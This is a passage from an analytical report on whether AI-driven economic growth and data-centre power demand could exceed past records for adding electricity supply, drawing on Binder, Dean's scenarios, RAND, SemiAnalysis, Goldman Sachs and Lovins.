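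Binder calculates that building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would badly damage the climate. At present costs, using nuclear power or solar power with batteries would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to closer to two. The solar estimate may be optimistic because it allows for only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *Part 1* who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply.

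### How fast solar panels could reproduce themselves

A solar-powered economy also has to use energy to make its panels. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* measures this by energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. In Binder's example, a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

If all the energy from existing panels went into making new ones, the number of panels would double in about 0.69 times the payback time. That is a week for the panel in the example and eight months for a panel with a payback time of one year, and good panels in sunny places already have shorter payback times than that. But an economy also needs energy for other things. If only a tenth of the energy went into new panels, those with a one-year payback time would take nearly seven years to double in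 number, which is slower than South Korea's growth. Much faster growth would therefore need panels and supporting equipment that take far less energy to make.

Binder has tried to design such a system. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes it as a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, with a doubling time measured in weeks. Epoch AI knew of no other public attempt at this kind of engineering that explicitly assumes advanced AI. The design shows what might be physically possible, but nobody has built it, so it is much weaker evidence than the input-output tables, which describe existing factories.

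Some living things can double in days or less. The AI Futures Project gives the example of algae that double twice a day, and a reader of *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on the same subject, points out that fruit flies can double their total weight in one to three days. These examples show that fast reproduction is possible in principle, but they are little evidence of how soon anyone could build a power system that grows that way.

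Sunlight would eventually limit growth on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy uses now. That is fewer than 12 doublings from today's level, so a robot economy that had grown as large as the present one could keep doubling every year for little more than a decade.

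### Objections to an industrial explosion

Most economists expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at most. Binder argues in *Part 1* that this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, and that the dispute is really about technology.

The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason partial automation might achieve much less. In their model, every task is essential, so the slowest tasks limit total output, which stays finite even if some other tasks are done in infinite amounts. An automated economy might be able to make robots and steel almost without limit, but its output would still be limited by work that only people can do.

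Binder's tables already include part of this objection, because in them no industry can replace one input with another, but they leave out tasks that only people can do. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could take over these tasks. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This reply depends on the assumed share, since production could only double if people were needed for half of all tasks. It also depends on workers moving into the remaining jobs quickly. But if one in 20 is about right, weak links would not keep power demand within precedent. Even if energy use grew half as fast as output, a 20-fold rise in world production would raise electricity demand by a factor of 4.5, or by more than 12,000 GW.

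Another objection is that growth this fast is too far outside experience to take seriously. Coefficient Giving lists this among the standard arguments against explosive growth, which it defines as growth of around 30 per cent a year. Yearly doubling is more than three times as fast. Coefficient Giving replies that growth has sped up greatly over history, so 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another increase. This is a fair reply to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it is not a reason to expect such growth by a particular date. Another argument on the list is that no part of the economy has shown explosive growth. AI data centres now have, although a small industry can grow quickly by drawing resources from larger ones.

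Some readers of *Part 1* thought that advanced chips would hold growth back because their supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so higher spending could make up for long delays, but acknowledged not having studied the question in detail. A single hard-to-expand product can matter more than its share of spending suggests, as the shortage of gas turbines shows. Input-output tables can easily obscure such a product because they group it with others that are simpler to make. Factories that need only older types of chip would be less affected by a shortage of advanced ones.

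Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support at least three doublings. The argument for growth beyond that depends on competition between countries. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the productive capacity of the second after two years. Binder expects this to make restraint difficult, and thinks regulation would slow the expansion without stopping it, because investors could move to any country that allowed it.

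Useful machines can also take a long time to spread. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant recalls writing about a delivery robot that seemed ready to appear everywhere. Six years later, the company behind it was much larger, but the robots were still not everywhere, perhaps because they needed repairs and human help and earned little profit. Binder considers a few years of delay a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. The delay matters more for a forecast of power demand because, with yearly doubling, a three-year delay cuts the demand expected on any given date to an eighth.

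The input-output calculations also give very little indication of how likely an industrial explosion is, though they show that one is possible. A note introducing a forum copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, makes this criticism. The maximum growth rate describes an economy that puts growth above almost everything else. Binder's adjustments for consumption and construction delays bring it closer to how real economies behave, but they do not estimate the chance that governments and investors will choose to grow that fast.

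### A slower scenario

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, which Dean published in November 2025, describes a slower scenario than *AI 2027*. Dean wrote it over three Sundays and warns that it is not well researched, but also calls it a very central picture of how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI does not fully automate programming at AI companies until January 2033. World economic growth averages 6 per cent a year until then, a rate that would double the economy in about 12 years.

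Even this growth could break the record for electricity output added in a year. If world electricity output grew as fast as the economy, at 6 per cent a year, it would rise by about 210 GW in the first year, or 1.2 times the record. If it grew half as fast, it would rise by 105 GW, less than the world added in 2024.

China would need a much larger expansion. By 2032 it would have 200 million robots and make another 100 million a year, about eight times the rate *AI 2027* projects for the end of 2028. At 1 kW each, the new robots would add 100 GW of demand a year, slightly more than China's record annual rise in electricity output. The added demand would probably be lower, because Dean expects these robots to cost only $2,000 each, and many would not be large or work around the clock.

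Dean also puts China's energy at five times that of the United States between 2028 and 2030, but does not specify the measure. China generated 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. If Dean means average output, and American output did not grow, China would have to add about 270 GW a year until 2030, three times its record annual increase. If he means generating capacity, China would have to add about 570 GW a year, only 5 per cent more than it built in 2025.

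The scenario then splits into two branches. In the slower one, China develops superintelligence in 2035 and puts it in charge of nearly a billion robots. By the end of that year, the number of robots and the available computing power are doubling every month. A billion robots drawing 1 kW each would use about 1,000 GW, so the next monthly doubling would add demand equal to six times the largest one-year increase in world electricity output.

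## Whether a past record limits what can be built

A forecast that needs several times the largest addition on record may still come true. How much the record counts against the forecast depends on what limited the builders who set the record and whether AI companies face the same limits.

*Actually power plants may be an AI training bottleneck*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from precedent that a power bottleneck is quite reasonable to expect, because Americans might have to build power plants about six times as fast as before. The post also calls the bottleneck "the type that can be solved by yelling at politicians", which suggests that the past building rate is not a fixed limit.

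A past record rules out a faster build-out only if builders were working as fast as they could in the record year, whatever limited them then still applies, and AI has to rely on the kind of supply the record covers.

Some records show what is feasible. China built 543 GW in 2025, which proves that a country can build that much in a year but is no evidence that 600 GW is impossible. Other records give a base rate. American output has grown by 11 to 16 GW in its better ordinary years, so a forecast of 40 GW needs to be justified. Physical limits, such as the sunlight reaching the Earth or the share of a fuel's energy that a turbine can turn into electricity, hold however much is spent. No forecast for 2030 comes close to a physical limit on total supply.

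Delivery times are harder to classify because their effect depends on the forecast's date. The wait for gas turbines can make a forecast for 2030 unachievable without affecting the same forecast for 2035, when the queue may be gone.

### Why the American record is low

American generation barely grew for most of two decades because customers did not want more electricity. Ostrovsky's evidence is the price, which stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, from 2000 to 2024. A shortage of power plants should have raised it. Electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

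Past electricity output therefore mostly reflects demand, and is weak evidence of how fast Americans could build. But decades of slow growth also changed the industry. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the American energy system is not equipped for rapid growth because it has had so little practice.

The wait for a grid connection is the clearest example. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Grid operators study requests in the order they arrive, and developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests they have made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the bill for grid upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million for a wind farm that was already operating.

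Under today's procedures, developers may not be able to match the gas boom of the early 2000s, even though turbines and power plants were less advanced then.

### Institutional and industrial bottlenecks

If procedures limit what can be built, governments can change them. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* takes this view, arguing that the United States is technically able to build the gas wells, pipelines and plants it needs and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

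RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) tries to measure how much more power reform could make available. The researchers started with 66 barriers and kept the 17 that the federal government could plausibly help remove by 2030.

| Problem | Example of a reform | Capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Simpler environmental reviews, sites on federal land | 16–54 GW |
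| Slow, costly grid connections | New plants share the connection of an existing plant | 65–130 GW |
| Underused transmission lines | Equipment that lets existing lines carry more | 0–7 GW or more |
| Backup and on-site generators that cannot help the grid | New rules for running them in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| All together | | 92–297 GW |

The total comes to 20 to 66 GW a year over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. This is capacity, and some of it would be backup generators that run for a few hours a year, so it is not comparable with the output record. The total could also fall below 92 GW, because that estimate assumes that the reforms happen. RAND warns that the reforms depend on one another, since faster permits achieve little while grid connections are backlogged.

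Experience in PJM, the grid that stretches from Chicago to New Jersey, suggests that faster connection studies alone would achieve less than hoped. *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that projects totalling about 57 GW there have finished their studies. Yet since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mainly because permits were refused, equipment was late or financing failed.

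*Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), lists bottlenecks in gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, as well as in memory and advanced packaging for chips. RAND's reforms would help with grid connections and transmission lines, but they would not increase the supply of turbines. Memory and packaging limit the production of chips rather than the supply of electricity. If chips run short first, data centers will not need the power that the missing chips would have used.

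### What AI companies can pay for power

Utilities usually build at a cost that households and factories can bear. AI companies can pay much more, because power is a small part of what they spend. Epoch AI worked out in 2024 what it would cost a developer to pay for gas plants as well as chips, using an H100 that costs $30,000 and needs 1.7 kW:

- power plant = 1.7 kW × $900–2,500 per kW, or about $1,500–4,000
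- electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour = about $2,000, enough for some 300 days
- total = up to $6,000, or 20% of the price of the chip

Epoch AI then allowed for better chips, expecting that by 2030 a dollar would buy eight times as much computing and each unit of computing would need a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would therefore need twice as much power, which raises the share from 20 to 40 per cent.

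The estimate's $2,500 plant included equipment to capture carbon dioxide, and a gas plant without it cost $900. Gas plants without it now cost about $2,500 too, so the top of the range is realistic even without carbon capture. The doubling looks doubtful, because the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat. If it stays flat, power will cost closer to 20 per cent of what the chips cost than 40 per cent.

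A company whose data centres earn enough can afford either share. Ontiveros and colleagues put Anthropic's implied revenue at tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt of electricity running all year costs $1.5 billion at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice what data centres were paying when Epoch AI wrote.

xAI has already paid to get power without waiting for the grid. When it opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on site, according to Works in Progress. Ostrovsky notes that xAI got 140 MW running there in 122 days.

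On-site power is also getting cheaper because some customers accept more interruptions. The usual target for a traditional data centre is 99.999 per cent availability, which allows about five minutes of failure a year and requires a lot of spare equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of Meta's AI data centres have a target of 99 per cent, which allows about 88 hours, and have no backup generators. They expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028, and sales of on-site equipment to pass 50 GW a year by 2029. By comparison, Kauf counted 47 GW in the entire American pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centres as of June 2026, including projects that developers had only proposed.

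A campus that Oracle and the developer STACK are planning in New Mexico shows that permitting and gas supply can delay even a well-funded project. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, trace its problems through public filings. The project was to have two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter permit. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power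 there before 2029.

### Using plants that already exist

AI could also grow without much construction, by using power plants that are idle except during the few hours a year when demand is highest. In 2024, 42 per cent of the capacity on the main Texas grid went unused for half the year.

According to Ostrovsky, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW of load if data centres cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 per cent, with the whole cut made during those peak hours. For a data centre that runs nonstop, that is about 22 hours of use a year. Connecting 76 GW this way could raise output by nearly four times the record annual rise, with existing plants burning more fuel.

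The estimate is evidence against treating the output record as a limit, but it does not show that data centres will do this. Ostrovsky says they would already be doing it if it were easy, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to keep it rare for now.

Owners can also keep old plants open. They closed fewer plants in 2025 than they had planned early that year, and by August they had delayed or cancelled over 3.6 GW of closures, according to EIA. A coal plant that stays open isn't counted as new capacity, but it can supply a data centre as well as a new gas plant can.

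### How much of a record year AI would get

The table shows how long the United States would take to supply AI with 100 GW around the clock if it added as much new supply every year as it did in one of its past years. AI has to share new supply with everyone else, so the table covers cases where it gets a quarter, half or all of it. China's record is included for comparison.

| Year repeated | Average output added | AI gets a quarter | AI gets half | AI gets all |
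|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2002, potential output of new gas plants | 52 GW | 7.7 years | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| United States, 2010, record rise in output | 20 GW | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| United States, 2025, potential output of new plants | 13 GW | 31 years | 15 years | 7.7 years |
| China, 2021, record rise in output | 86 GW | 4.7 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

At an average load of 70 per cent, every figure would be 30 per cent lower.

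Half is a reasonable guess for the share of growth in generation that goes to data centres as a whole. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) counts 8.5 GW of new American data-centre capacity in 2025 and assumes that data centres run at 70 per cent of capacity. The new capacity would therefore draw 6 GW, or a little over two-fifths of that year's 14 GW rise in generation. The IEA expects data centres to account for about half of the growth to 2030. If data centres take those shares, reaching 100 GW by 2030 would require something like the gas boom, and repeating 2010 every year would be far too slow.

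Even the table's figures may overstate the useful supply, because they measure average output. Grid operators care more about firm capacity, the supply they can rely on when the grid is under the most strain. Solar farms all produce during the same hours, so each new one does less to prevent an evening shortage. Four-hour batteries also help less as more are built, because once a grid has enough of them, the remaining shortages last longer than four hours.

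Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the United States is adding barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, net of retirements, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. AI would have to take all of this new capacity for five to seven years to get 100 GW. They expect spare firm capacity to run out nationally by 2027. PJM's auction for 2027–28 has already fallen short, leaving it with a reserve of 14.4 per cent against a target of 20 per cent.

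The same analysts forecast that new data-centre capacity will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. The 84 GW is apparently for 2030 alone, since they expect on-site equipment to exceed 50 GW a year before then. At 70 per cent load, it would need 59 GW of output, about three times the record. They think developers will manage this by bypassing the grid, so they see slow growth in grid supply as a reason to expect a boom in private power plants.

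### Plans and completions in 2025 and 2026

Developers have been completing power plants more slowly than they planned. By the middle of 2025, they had completed about 23 GW and planned another 41 GW by December. They finished about 30 GW of that 41 GW, or 73 per cent, based on totals EIA later published. By the middle of 2026, they had completed only about a quarter of the solar planned for that year.

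Most of the missing plants have been delayed rather than cancelled. Taylor and Reolfi (2026) find in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* that developers cancelled only 2.9 per cent of planned fossil-fuel capacity and 4.7 per cent of planned clean capacity in 2025. These rates are much lower than the 72 per cent for connection requests because many requests are speculative or duplicates and never become firm plans.

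Data centres are delayed about as often as power plants. According to Goldman Sachs, 72 per cent of data centres due within a year have opened on time. The bank's analysts expect about 60 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to be on time, and about 50 per cent of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. They blame shortages of equipment and labour, and developers who apply in several regions but build only at the best site.

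Despite those delays, the analysts still expect rapid growth, with 13.6 GW of new data-centre capacity in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. The bank's summary describes these additions as scheduled, but they seem to already allow for delays. Developers completed 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and the analysts expect another 11.5 GW in the rest of the year after their adjustments, which makes 13.7 GW, almost the same as the forecast for 2026. Halving the forecast would therefore count the delays twice.

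The investment bank forecasts that American data centres will draw 41 GW in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027. The increase of 25 GW is 1.25 times the output record. The 36 GW of new capacity is also more than the 27 GW that Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implies for American AI that year, although the bank's figure covers data centres of every kind.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a more pessimistic estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late. As much as 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

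Knuhtsen and colleagues object that such counts take developers' announcements at face value. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction in the United States for 2026, but satellite images show more than that at the sites of the two largest cloud companies alone. Over six months, SemiAnalysis has changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 per cent for data centres that the cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 per cent for rented ones. The firm sells these forecasts, so it has a reason to criticise those of its rivals. Still, its examples of unrealistic projects are persuasive. One developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas whose first 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site.

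Real projects also fall behind schedule. A company building for the cloud provider Nebius in New Jersey promised 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate sites had 0.3 GW in operation, out of more than 9 GW projected by 2029.

The evidence so far suggests that power plants will be built at about past rates and data centres faster. American electricity output grew by 14 GW in 2025, well within the historical range, while data-centre additions set a record. These two trends can continue together only while there is spare capacity to use or developers bring their own generators. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the spare capacity will last about another year.

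### The case that demand forecasts are inflated

Past build-out rates would not matter if AI never needed the power. Amory Lovins, who teaches energy efficiency at Stanford, uses the record of earlier forecasts to argue that it may not. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he recalls that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. In a later article, *AI*, Lovins and Locke report that actual demand was less than a tenth of the forecast. They estimate that investors in the electricity industry permanently lost $120 billion after the dot-com crash, and that another $80 billion went into infrastructure long before anyone needed it.

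The gas boom, the best American precedent, shows that developers can open 58 GW of plants in a year, but they did so partly because they expected demand that never came.

Lovins also argues that data centres caused only about 5 per cent of the growth in world electricity use in 2024, and that AI's efficiency roughly quadruples each year. He put AI's share of data-centre power at 11 per cent in 2025. That estimate now looks much too low, since the share is about 31 per cent in Gartner's figures for 2026. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025, according to Kauf, which is roughly 8 GW worldwide. Efficiency gains have not stopped the growth, because companies have used them to build larger models and sell new services. Kauf expects much of the future growth to come from AI agents, which use far more energy per request than simple chatbots.

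The critique is stronger against forecasts based on lists of proposed projects. Lovins reports that Texas had requests to connect 99 GW of large new loads in February 2025, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report more than 410 GW in April 2026. The state's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 GW of the 2026 requests as phantom demand, so even analysts who expect a huge boom agree with Lovins about most of the queue. Forecasts that start from chip production, like Dean's, avoid this error, but they still assume customers will keep paying for the chips.

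Lovins is much less sceptical about supply and thinks solar, wind and batteries can grow fast enough to meet AI's power demand. He and Locke note that China added 1 GW of solar and wind every six hours in May 2025. The pace was that high because developers were rushing to beat a change in prices that June. Over a full year it would give 1,460 GW, more than three times what China added in all of 2025.

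Doubts about demand can slow new supply even if they are wrong. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), a forecast that is too high can leave other customers paying for plants nobody needs, while one that is too low raises the risk of blackouts. Lovins and Locke want utilities to sell power to new data centres only under contracts that repay the whole investment whether or not the data centre uses the power. Utilities have begun to ask for such guarantees. In 2026 the data-centre company Switch arranged a letter of credit worth several billion dollars to back its promises.
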